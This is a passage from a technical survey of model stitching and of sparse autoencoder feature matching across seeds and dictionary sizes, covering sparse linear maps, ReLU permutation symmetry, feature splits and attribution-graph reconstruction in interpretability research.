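A map between two networks can predict almost all of a layer's variance and still lose the part that later layers use. Suppose network B has the neurons b1 = g + h and b2 = g − h, where g is a strong signal with variance 0.99 and h is an independent weak one with variance 0.01. The next layer subtracts b2 from b1 and classifies the image by the sign of the result, so it uses only h. Network A has one neuron for g and one for h, and an unpenalized fit reproduces b1 and b2 exactly. But h has a correlation of only ±0.1 with b1 and b2, so a lasso with a threshold of 0.24, as in the conv1 model of Li and colleagues, drops it. After a refit, g alone still explains 99% of the variance of b1 and b2, but the map now predicts the same value for both neurons. The difference between them is always zero, and classification falls to chance.

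Stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, can detect this loss:

1. Freeze the weights of both trained networks.
2. Run an image through network A up to the chosen layer.
3. Apply a map to the activations, usually a weight matrix plus a constant for each neuron. In convolutional layers, this is a 1×1 convolution, as in the mapping layer of Li and colleagues.
4. Feed the result into the later layers of network B.
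5. Divide the accuracy of this combined network by B's own accuracy. The ratio is the relative accuracy.

The map can be fitted in two ways. **Direct matching** fits it to B's activations, for example by least squares or lasso, and uses B's later layers only to measure the result. **Task-loss matching** trains the map through B's frozen later layers so that the output agrees with the correct labels or with B's own output. In the example, task-loss matching would keep h, but it might also replace b1 with h and b2 with −h. This replacement classifies every image as B does, even though R² for each neuron is only 0.01.

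Csiszárik and colleagues saw accuracy and R² diverge in this way in their ten-layer network. When they started from the least-squares map and trained it on the task loss, the output improved while R² fell. R² had to fall because least squares had already maximized it, but the improved output shows that the map that best predicted the activations was not the most useful one. In ResNet-20, direct matching lost most of the accuracy at several layers where task-loss matching kept nearly all of it.

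Direct matching also penalizes errors that have no effect on the rest of the network. If B's value before the ReLU is −1 and the map predicts −3, the squared error is 4, but the ReLU turns both values into 0. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) makes this point about stitching in general. Csiszárik and colleagues found that giving large activations more weight in the fit improved accuracy considerably over ordinary least squares.

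### Accuracy as the map gets sparser

For each penalty in their L1 experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues trained five maps by direct matching, for 200 passes through the data, and five by task-loss matching, for 30 passes. The maps joined ten-layer networks that average 86.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

With direct matching, as noted earlier, accuracy dropped sharply at around 80 to 90% zeros. With task-loss matching, it declined much less steeply, and the maps still worked at sparsities where direct matching had failed. What those percentages mean depends on the width of the layer:

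| Neurons in layer | Inputs per neuron at 80% zeros | Inputs per neuron at 90% zeros | Zeros in a one-to-one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 93.8% |
| 32 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 96.9% |
| 64 | 12.8 | 6.4 | 98.4% |

If the neurons corresponded exactly one-to-one, even a tiny penalty would remove every other weight, and accuracy would hold up to the last column. The early drop therefore rules out an exact permutation. It is weaker evidence against a correspondence between small groups of neurons, which Csiszárik and colleagues also had in mind when they concluded that the relation between layers is typically not combinatorial. The penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, and they don't report refitting them, so B's later layers may have failed partly because their inputs were too small. Training on the task loss can compensate for this, because shrinkage that harms the output raises the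 loss.

The cutoff of 10⁻⁴ for counting a weight as zero could also have affected the two fits differently. The learning rate was 0.01 for direct matching and 0.001 for task-loss matching, so weights fluctuating around zero moved in larger steps under direct matching and were less likely to end up below the cutoff. Some direct maps may therefore have been effectively sparser than their counts of nonzero weights indicate. Refitting on a fixed number of inputs, as in the relaxed lasso, would avoid both problems.

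### Why a ReLU singles out permutations

A permutation with positive rescaling is the sparsest invertible map, and there is a theoretical reason to test it separately. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey and colleagues ask which invertible linear changes before a nonlinearity can be undone by a linear change after it. For a ReLU, this means finding matrices $A$ and $B$ such that, for every input $x$,

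$$\operatorname{ReLU}(Ax) = B\,\operatorname{ReLU}(x).$$

Their proof compares slopes, but the result also follows from where each side bends. The i-th output on the left bends where the weighted sum in row i of $A$ crosses zero. The right side is a weighted sum of separate ReLUs, so it can bend only where a single coordinate of $x$ crosses zero. Each row of $A$ must therefore have exactly one nonzero entry, and because $A$ is invertible, these entries lie in different columns. They must also be positive. If one were −1, then setting the matching coordinate of $x$ to −1 and the others to 0 would make that output 1 on the left and 0 on the right. So $A$ is a permutation with positive rescaling, and $B$ is the same matrix.

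A rotation fails this test. Suppose one pair of neurons has the values x₁ and x₂ before the ReLU, and a second pair has x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. After the ReLU, the first pair gives (1, 0) for both of the inputs (1, −1) and (1, −2), but the second pair gives (0, 2) for the first input and (0, 3) for the second, so no map, linear or not, can compute the second pair's outputs from the first pair's.

Godfrey and colleagues checked this on a five-layer convolutional network. They applied a random transformation before one ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 passes through the data. The network lost much less accuracy after a random permutation with rescaling than after a random rotation.

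This argument covers the changes that preserve a network's function on all possible inputs, but two training runs may differ in other ways. To test how nearly such a change accounts for the difference between trained networks, Godfrey and colleagues stitched 32 pairs of these networks (average accuracy 91.3%) at their ReLU layers. They used task-loss matching to optimize over permutations with rescaling. Because gradient descent cannot move between permutations, they trained a matrix of nonnegative weights whose rows and columns each sum to 1, then rounded it to the nearest permutation.

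An unrestricted linear map nearly preserved the original accuracy. Permutations lost less than about 10 percentage points in all but one layer. Maps of rank 1, which pass everything through a single weighted sum, did significantly worse than permutations even though they have almost twice as many adjustable weights. Independently trained networks therefore come fairly close to matching one-to-one in function, but a gap remains. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the networks may mix features differently in each neuron, an idea that Longon and colleagues later tested. In vision transformers, where the stitched blocks do not end in a nonlinearity, permutations did badly, as the theory predicts.

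### Permutations against lasso maps

In a smaller experiment, Godfrey and colleagues compared these permutations with L1-penalized maps trained on the task loss. They counted a weight as zero if its absolute value was at most 0.001, and plotted the drop in accuracy against sparsity for 32 pairs of networks. A permutation of n neurons has a sparsity of 1 − 1/n, which is 98.4% for 64 neurons and 99.6% for 256.

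The permutations lost little accuracy for how sparse they were. In the last layer, their sparsity and accuracy nearly matched those of the lasso maps at λ = 0.01, so an L1 penalty strong enough to leave about one input per neuron gave no clear improvement over a permutation there. But the lasso was at a disadvantage because the penalty shrank its weights, while the permutation's scale factors were not penalized. The comparison also provides little evidence about maps with two to five inputs per neuron, which matter most for split and rotated features. Testing those would require a refitted map with exactly k inputs per neuron, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

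### When a task-loss map works for the wrong reason

Good accuracy after task-loss matching is weak evidence that two layers represent the same things. *Model Stitching* reported unexpectedly high accuracies for small ResNets in 2022. For *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. They stitched every pair of layers and checked whether each layer was most similar to itself within its own network, and to the layer at the same depth in another network.

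| Measure | Itself: ResNet | Itself: transformer | Other seed: ResNet | Other seed: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, accuracy | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, prediction error | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

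Some failures of task-loss matching may be near-ties, since many stitched networks reach almost full accuracy and tiny differences then decide which layer scores highest. In a second test that avoids this problem, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to tell its normal activations from unusual ones. These detectors could often separate the output of task-loss maps from B's real activations almost perfectly, even when the stitched network was accurate. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the detectors classified its output as normal.

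In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) removed the shared information altogether. They stitched a network trained only on patches of plain colour into one trained on grey handwritten digits, and trained the map between them so that the digit network would classify each colour as a particular digit. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on digits. Random noise also worked, as long as it formed one cluster per class.

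Even a sparse map can preserve B's accuracy without connecting neurons that share features. If each of ten classes forms a tight cluster in A, the map only has to move the ten cluster centres to places that B already classifies correctly. That gives ten equations for each receiving neuron, which nine weights and a constant are generally enough to solve. In a layer of 64 neurons, nine inputs per neuron means 86% zeros, which is within the range where the task-loss maps of Csiszárik and colleagues still worked. Their success at that sparsity therefore need not mean that the connected neurons share features, especially in late layers, where classes are well separated. A map with one or two inputs per neuron has much less freedom to fit the cluster centres in this way.

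A nonzero weight in a task-loss map thus means only that a neuron of A helps B's later layers give the right output. Claiming that two neurons correspond also requires a good R² for the receiving neuron on held-out images. Choosing the inputs by direct matching, refitting them and using stitching only as a check would be safer. A useful baseline is a task-loss map of the same sparsity from clustered noise. Balogh and Jelasity note that task-loss matching can still show that two layers are *not* functionally similar. With a sparse map, even that conclusion requires care, because a poor result may be due to training that got stuck or a penalty that was too strong.

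### Direct matching can be fooled too

Direct matching avoids the unusual activations, but it can still confuse features that always occur together. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on copies with an added coloured pixel that revealed the class. The second network did barely better than guessing on the ordinary images, so it had learned to rely on the pixel. On images with the pixel, both kinds of matching still made the two networks look very similar in the deep layers. If every cat picture has a pixel that marks it as a cat, a neuron that detects that pixel can predict one that detects cats.

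They instead fit the map to B's responses to synthetic images, then test it on real ones. To make each synthetic image, they start from noise and adjust it until network A represents it almost exactly like a real image. If B relies on other cues, it responds to the synthetic images differently, and the fit fails. The similarity of the pixel network quickly fell to chance, while that of a network from another seed fell less. The same images could be used for a sparse direct fit, to test whether the few neurons it selects share a feature or merely co-occur.

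### Newer kinds of stitching

One compromise between the two kinds of fit is to match B's final features, just before the classifier, instead of its activations at the stitch. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*. They joined two large pretrained image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, after the second of 24 layers. On a difficult classification dataset, task-loss matching reached 25.1% accuracy, direct matching 49.4% and final-feature matching 51.4%, while SigLIP2 alone reached 53.5%. Small errors at the stitch had grown into large ones by the last layer, particularly for early stitches. Their map was a small nonlinear network, so there is no single matrix of weights to inspect, but one could train a sparse linear map in the same way.

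Whichever fit one uses, stitching needs to be tested in both directions. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that a perfect stitch from A to B shows only that A has all the information about the task that B has. They propose scoring both directions and taking the lower score. In the merged case from earlier, B's separate neurons for f1 and f2 can always replace A's neuron f1 + f2, but the stitch from A to B fails if B's later layers need f1 alone. They also show that similarity depends on which maps one allows. Two layers may be equivalent under dense maps and very different under maps with three inputs per neuron.

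Recent work on constrained stitching mostly restricts the geometry of the map rather than the number of inputs. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) trains scaled maps with orthonormal rows to reproduce a network's behaviour, and *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) uses orthogonal maps. Both let every neuron in one network contribute to every neuron in the other, so they cannot show which small groups of neurons correspond. Nobody seems to have repeated the L1 stitching experiments since 2022, although *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applies a related output test to matched SAE features.

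## Sparse maps between the features of two sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so even a perfect map between two networks' neurons may only relate one mixture to another. Much recent work therefore compares the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE approximates a layer's activations x on one input as

$$x \approx b + \sum_k z_k(x)\, d_k,$$

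where each SAE feature k has a fixed direction $d_k$ and a nonnegative coefficient $z_k(x)$ that is zero on most inputs. The SAE computes a score for each feature by comparing x with another learned vector, the feature's encoder row. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive score as a coefficient and relies on an L1 penalty during training to make most scores negative. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest.

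Researchers usually compare two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model. Both SAEs then receive the same information, so any difference between their features comes from the SAEs. Each SAE also has far more features than the layer has dimensions, for example 16,384 features for a layer with 512 neurons. Almost any direction is then an exact weighted sum of 512 features from the other SAE, so a good fit is meaningful only if it uses few features.

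### How much two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features one-to-one between SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They counted a feature as shared if matching by direction and matching by encoder row gave it the same partner, both with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features on the language model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. In a comparison of nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

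The standard is lenient, since a partner at a cosine of 0.7 accounts for only 49% of a direction's squared length. At least one of the features without a partner is meaningful. It responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. The feature assigned to it in the other SAE had a cosine of about 0.10 with it and an unrelated description.

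Seed dependence varies with the type of SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) call a feature stable if at least 95% of the SAEs trained with other seeds have a feature whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% do. On GPT-2, 52% of a TopK SAE's features were stable and 10% were unstable. A ReLU SAE with about the same number of active features had 81% stable and 0.3% unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE. Longer training also reduced the unstable share, though it levelled off at about 8%.

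### One feature as a sum of several

A feature of one SAE that matches no single feature of another might still be a sum of a few of the other's features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* tests this on a small language model, Pythia-70M. For the paper, Karl Li (not the Li of the AlexNet study) trained TopK SAEs on layers 3 and 4 from six seeds. Each SAE has 16,384 features, of which 32 are active at a time.

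For each pair of seeds, Karl Li used matching pursuit to approximate every layer-3 direction of SAE A as a nonnegative weighted sum of SAE B's directions, and did the same for every layer-4 encoder row. The procedure stopped when the remaining error was at most 0.436 of the target vector's length, or after 32 vectors. A single vector at a cosine of 0.9 to the target leaves the same error, so a fit that meets this threshold explains at least 81% of the target's squared length.

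The attribution graph between the two layers provides a test of both maps together. It is a matrix W whose entries give the rate at which a layer-4 feature's score changes with a layer-3 feature's coefficient. If D holds the layer-3 directions as columns, E the layer-4 encoder rows, and J the derivatives of the model's own computation between the layers, then W = EJD. Suppose that the maps M and N are exact, so that $D_A = D_B M$ and $E_A = N E_B$. It follows that

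$$W_A = E_A J D_A = N E_B J D_B M = N W_B M.$$

The maps can therefore rebuild one seed's graph from the other's without any one-to-one matching. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the squared size of the true graph.

On the whole graph, the sparse maps scored 0.57 and a one-to-one matching 0.22. Letting several features of A use the same vector of B, as in a semi-matching, only raised the score to about 0.25. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from adding vectors together. On a separate sample, the score rose as Karl Li allowed more vectors per feature:

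| Vectors allowed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the whole graph | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Each doubling still adds at least 0.05. If most features corresponded to groups of two to four, the score should level off soon after four. The sizes of the individual fits also suggest that small groups are the exception:

| Vectors of B needed | Layer-3 directions | Layer-4 encoder rows |
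|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% |
| 2 to 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 to 32 | 36% | 8% |
| Not fitted with 32 | 29% | 76% |

Before the measurement, Karl Li specified that compact maps should fit at least half of the vectors and typically need no more than four vectors for each. The maps for the directions narrowly missed this standard, needing a median of five vectors for each direction they fitted. The maps for the encoder rows missed it because they fitted only 24% of the rows. Even between two SAEs with the same random start, trained on the same data in a different order, only 30% of the directions had a single counterpart.

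The maps easily beat two random baselines. When Karl Li gave each feature the same number of randomly chosen vectors and refitted the weights, the score never exceeded 0.003. Shuffling B's features under the fitted maps gave about −0.5, which is worse than predicting a graph of zeros. Unlike matching pursuit, neither baseline searches for good vectors. A harder baseline rotates all of B's vectors together at random, which preserves the angles between them, and repeats the search. None of the directions then had a successful fit, and the score was 0.13, so most of the maps' score of 0.57 reflects a real correspondence.

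The significance of a single fit depends on how many vectors it uses. Among 16,384 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one closest to a given target has a cosine of about 0.18 with it, so each added vector removes roughly 3% of the remaining squared length. Five vectors chosen this way would explain about 15% of the target's squared length, and 32 would explain a little over 60%. A five-vector fit that explains 81% is therefore far better than chance, while one that needs 30 vectors is much less impressive.

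### What changes when only active features count

At each position in a text, only 32 features of each SAE are active, and researchers normally read the graph for those features alone. Karl Li therefore also scored how well the maps rebuild the part of A's graph that connects A's active features. The score was 0.85 when the maps could use all of B's features, but 0.47 when they could use only B's active features.

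The fall occurs because the maps often express an active feature of A as a sum that includes inactive features of B. The TopK SAEs keep only the 32 highest-scoring features and set the other coefficients to zero, however close their scores are to the cutoff. When Karl Li added B's inactive features back, starting with those nearest the cutoff, the first tenth recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth. Li concluded that the lost part lies on features just below the cutoff, but "just below" is loose, because a tenth of the inactive features is about 1,600, or 50 times the number of active ones.

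One-to-one matching scored 0.36 on the active features, so the advantage of the sparse maps falls from 0.35 on the whole graph to 0.11 on these features. Much of what the sums add comes from features that the other SAE is not using on that input. This is the opposite of what we would expect if B divided A's feature into parts that occur together, because those parts should all be active whenever A's feature is. A division into alternatives, such as left-turned and right-turned faces, could leave some parts inactive. Close single counterparts are active together much more consistently. When a layer-4 feature was active, its partner at a cosine of 0.9 or more was active in 84% of cases, compared with 8% after shuffling the positions.

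### Unstable features in a shared subspace

If two SAEs divide the same subspace along different axes, sums of one SAE's features will fit the other's features well even though no feature has been split. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this in 96 TopK SAEs trained from different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Removing unstable features reduced the SAE's accuracy much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features.

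Individually, these unstable features rarely recurred, but together they occupied much the same region in every seed. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions uses, was 59 to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80 to 81% for stable features. The main axes of one seed's unstable features described another seed's unstable features almost as well as its own. A classifier that learned to recognize unstable features by their direction in one seed worked nearly as well in others, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of up to about 0.73. Labelling every feature unstable would score below 0.2.

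Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They placed 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane, and trained SAEs on sums of eight features at a time. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features in nearly every run, but a feature that an SAE learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. This is another example of the rotated pattern. The researchers say the experiment shows a possible mechanism but does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

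The shared region is also very large. If the model was the smallest GPT-2, whose layers have 768 dimensions, the unstable features use roughly 450 to 500 of them. A random subspace of that size would already capture about 60% of any direction's squared length. The result supports the idea that different seeds share a region but divide it along different axes. It does not identify small groups of features that correspond between seeds.

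Gerasimov and colleagues normally allowed several features to share a counterpart. When they required one-to-one matches instead, almost the same features had matches. Of the features matched under at least one of the two rules, 97.8% were matched under both. Paulo and Belrose also found that the choice of rule made little difference.

This is evidence against many duplicates and simple splits. If a direction in one SAE is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions in the other, both parts have a cosine of 0.707 with it, just enough to count as a match. One-to-one matching would leave one of them out, so if two-way splits were common, the matched sets should have differed. With three parts, each cosine is 0.58 and neither method would find a match. The 0.978 is therefore weak evidence about larger groups or rotations.

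### Replacing one feature with a group

Another test is to remove a feature from a model's activations and check whether removing features of a second SAE has the same effect. Karl Li applied it to two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. For each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 features from each and matched every one to a feature in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

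Karl Li removes a feature by subtracting its coefficient times its direction at every image position, then runs the rest of the model. A pair of matched features passes if the two resulting changes in the output differ by at most a quarter of the first change's squared size. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the setting. When Karl Li shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

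Similar directions are not enough to pass, because the features must also be active at the same positions and with similar strength. At the layer itself, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where c is the cosine of the directions, ρ the cosine of the two features' coefficients over all positions, and r the ratio of the coefficients' overall sizes. With c = 0.96, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the error is 0.27, which is already too high. If c is 0.7, no values of ρ and r bring it below 0.51. A single counterpart with such a different direction is therefore bound to fail at this layer, although a group might still succeed.

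Karl Li tried two ways of grouping features for the weak matches, in which the directions or the encoder rows had a cosine of at most 0.7. One was a greedy search that added at most eight features of the second SAE, without rescaling them. The other was ridge regression, which gave a weight to every feature of the second SAE.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features |
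|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that pass with the single match | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Weak matches | 2,048 | 1,222 | 544 |
| Weak matches that pass with the single match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak matches that pass with up to eight features | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Weak matches that pass with ridge regression | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Weak matches for which the search added no feature | 1,953 | 1,088 | 466 |

Groups rescued at most 2% of the weak matches in any setting. This is strong evidence against clean splits, in which one feature's contribution equals the sum of several others', because the greedy search should find such splits easily. The search could not reconstruct a part from the whole. But if two-way splits were the main cause of weak matches and occurred equally often in either SAE, about a third of the weak matches would be wholes. For eight-way splits, the share would be a ninth. The search rescued fewer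 than 1% even in the best setting.

But the same test would fail for rotated features, even if the two SAEs covered the same plane. Suppose B's features carry independent signals $f_1$ and $f_2$, each with variance 1, along perpendicular directions, and A's features lie at 45° to them, with no ReLU. Removing one of A's features subtracts $(f_1 + f_2)/2$ along both of B's directions. B's features can only subtract a multiple of $f_1$ along the first and a multiple of $f_2$ along the second. The best weights are one half each, which leaves an error of 0.5, twice the limit. The greedy search would add nothing, because removing either of B's features at full strength does not reduce the error.

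The ablation results and the shared subspaces are therefore compatible. Removing both features on each side would subtract the same thing from the activations, so a test of rotated groups has to remove whole groups from both SAEs, but Karl Li always removed a single feature from the first SAE. The SAEs in this study were quite dense, with an average of 552 of 6,144 features active at each position in the setting with the fewest passes, so the failure rates may not carry over to sparser SAEs.

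### Splits between dictionaries of different sizes

An SAE's list of directions is often called its dictionary, and researchers have mostly studied splits by varying the dictionary's size. One feature in a small dictionary may cover a broad concept that a larger dictionary divides among several features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction and so carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, while others could replace features in the smaller SAE that behaved similarly. Leask also trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE and found that many features of larger SAEs decompose into combinations of features like those of a smaller SAE.

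In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) expressed the feature directions of small SAEs as sums of feature directions from a large one. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. One feature in a 4,096-feature SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and the largest SAE had separate features for these. As with neurons, the same fit can be read as several features merging into one or as one feature splitting into several.

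Activations are more informative. In a 512-feature SAE, Peng and colleagues found a feature for text beginning with "a" that was active on 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". In a 2,048-feature SAE, the corresponding feature was active on only 24% of them, and a new feature was active on 87%. This is a split in the ordinary sense, because a more specific feature replaced the general one on some of the inputs. In still larger SAEs, the general feature recovered. The loss disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest ones, so the split may have come mainly from too strict a limit on active features.

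Most features did not split. About 70% of the directions in 4,096-feature SAEs had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE, and features that were active more often were more likely to persist.

If sums of several vectors indicate splits, features of a narrow SAE should need such sums more often when the other SAE is much wider. Karl Li fitted the directions of SAEs with 2,048 features using those of SAEs with 16,384, and 85.5% of the successful fits used two or more vectors. Between two wide SAEs at the same stage of training, the figure was 87.8%. Sums were therefore no more common when the SAEs differed eightfold in size, which suggests that most of them have a cause other than splitting.

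### When a sum is a real split

One such cause is that the directions of related features are not unique. Peng and colleagues consider a general feature with direction $d_p$ and coefficient $z_p$ that is active whenever a more specific one, with $d_c$ and $z_c$, is active. For any λ of zero or more,

$$z_p d_p + z_c d_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,d_p + z_c\,(d_c - \lambda d_p).$$

Both sides use two features, which are active on exactly the same inputs, so neither the reconstruction nor the number of active features favours a particular value of λ. SAEs trained from two seeds may therefore learn different values. Suppose A has the specific direction $d_c$ and B has $d_c - 0.5d_p$, where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are perpendicular. Their cosine is 0.89, which narrowly fails Karl Li's tolerance for a single counterpart. Adding half of $d_p$ to B's direction gives A's exactly, so the fit uses two vectors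 even though each SAE has one specific feature and no split has occurred. Fitting B's direction from A's features needs a negative weight, which Karl Li's maps don't allow.

A loose tolerance makes the choice of vectors more ambiguous. Karl Li proves that if two sums both fit a direction to within an error τ, their weights differ by at most 2τ/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of the vectors and is low when the vectors overlap. Since σ is at most 1 for vectors of length 1, the bound at τ = 0.436 is at least 0.87, which is too weak to show that the chosen vectors are the only suitable ones.

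A theorem by Peng and colleagues suggests that dictionaries should be less flexible than this. They assume that a model's activations are exact sums of at most K features from a fixed list, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that any shorter list that describes every input exactly must use at least 2K features on some inputs. But real SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, and related features often occur together, so several dictionaries may do about equally well.

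Real splits between seeds occur in at least one controlled setting. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, studied a variant of the SAE whose basic unit is a block, a three-dimensional subspace, instead of a single direction. Rotating the axes within a block changes nothing, so it cannot make seeds differ. They created 128 artificial features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices, and trained the model from ten seeds.

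Every feature had a single block that recovered it well in at least one seed. In other seeds, some of the same features needed two nearly perpendicular blocks, each capturing a different part of the shape. During training, both blocks began to specialize on the feature at about the same time, overlapped, and then moved apart. The splits persisted when the model had exactly as many blocks as features, so spare capacity was not the cause. When Jerpelea and Ananthram discouraged overlapping blocks from being active together, the share of curved features the model recovered well rose from 77% to 90%.

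Jerpelea and Ananthram could recognize these splits because they had made the features and knew when each was present. In a language model, the closest substitute is to check when the features in a sum are active. If B has split a feature of A, each of B's parts should be active mainly on inputs where A's feature is active, and together they should cover those inputs. If B only uses different axes for the same subspace, its features will also be active on inputs where A's feature is not, and reproducing them from A will require other features in that subspace.
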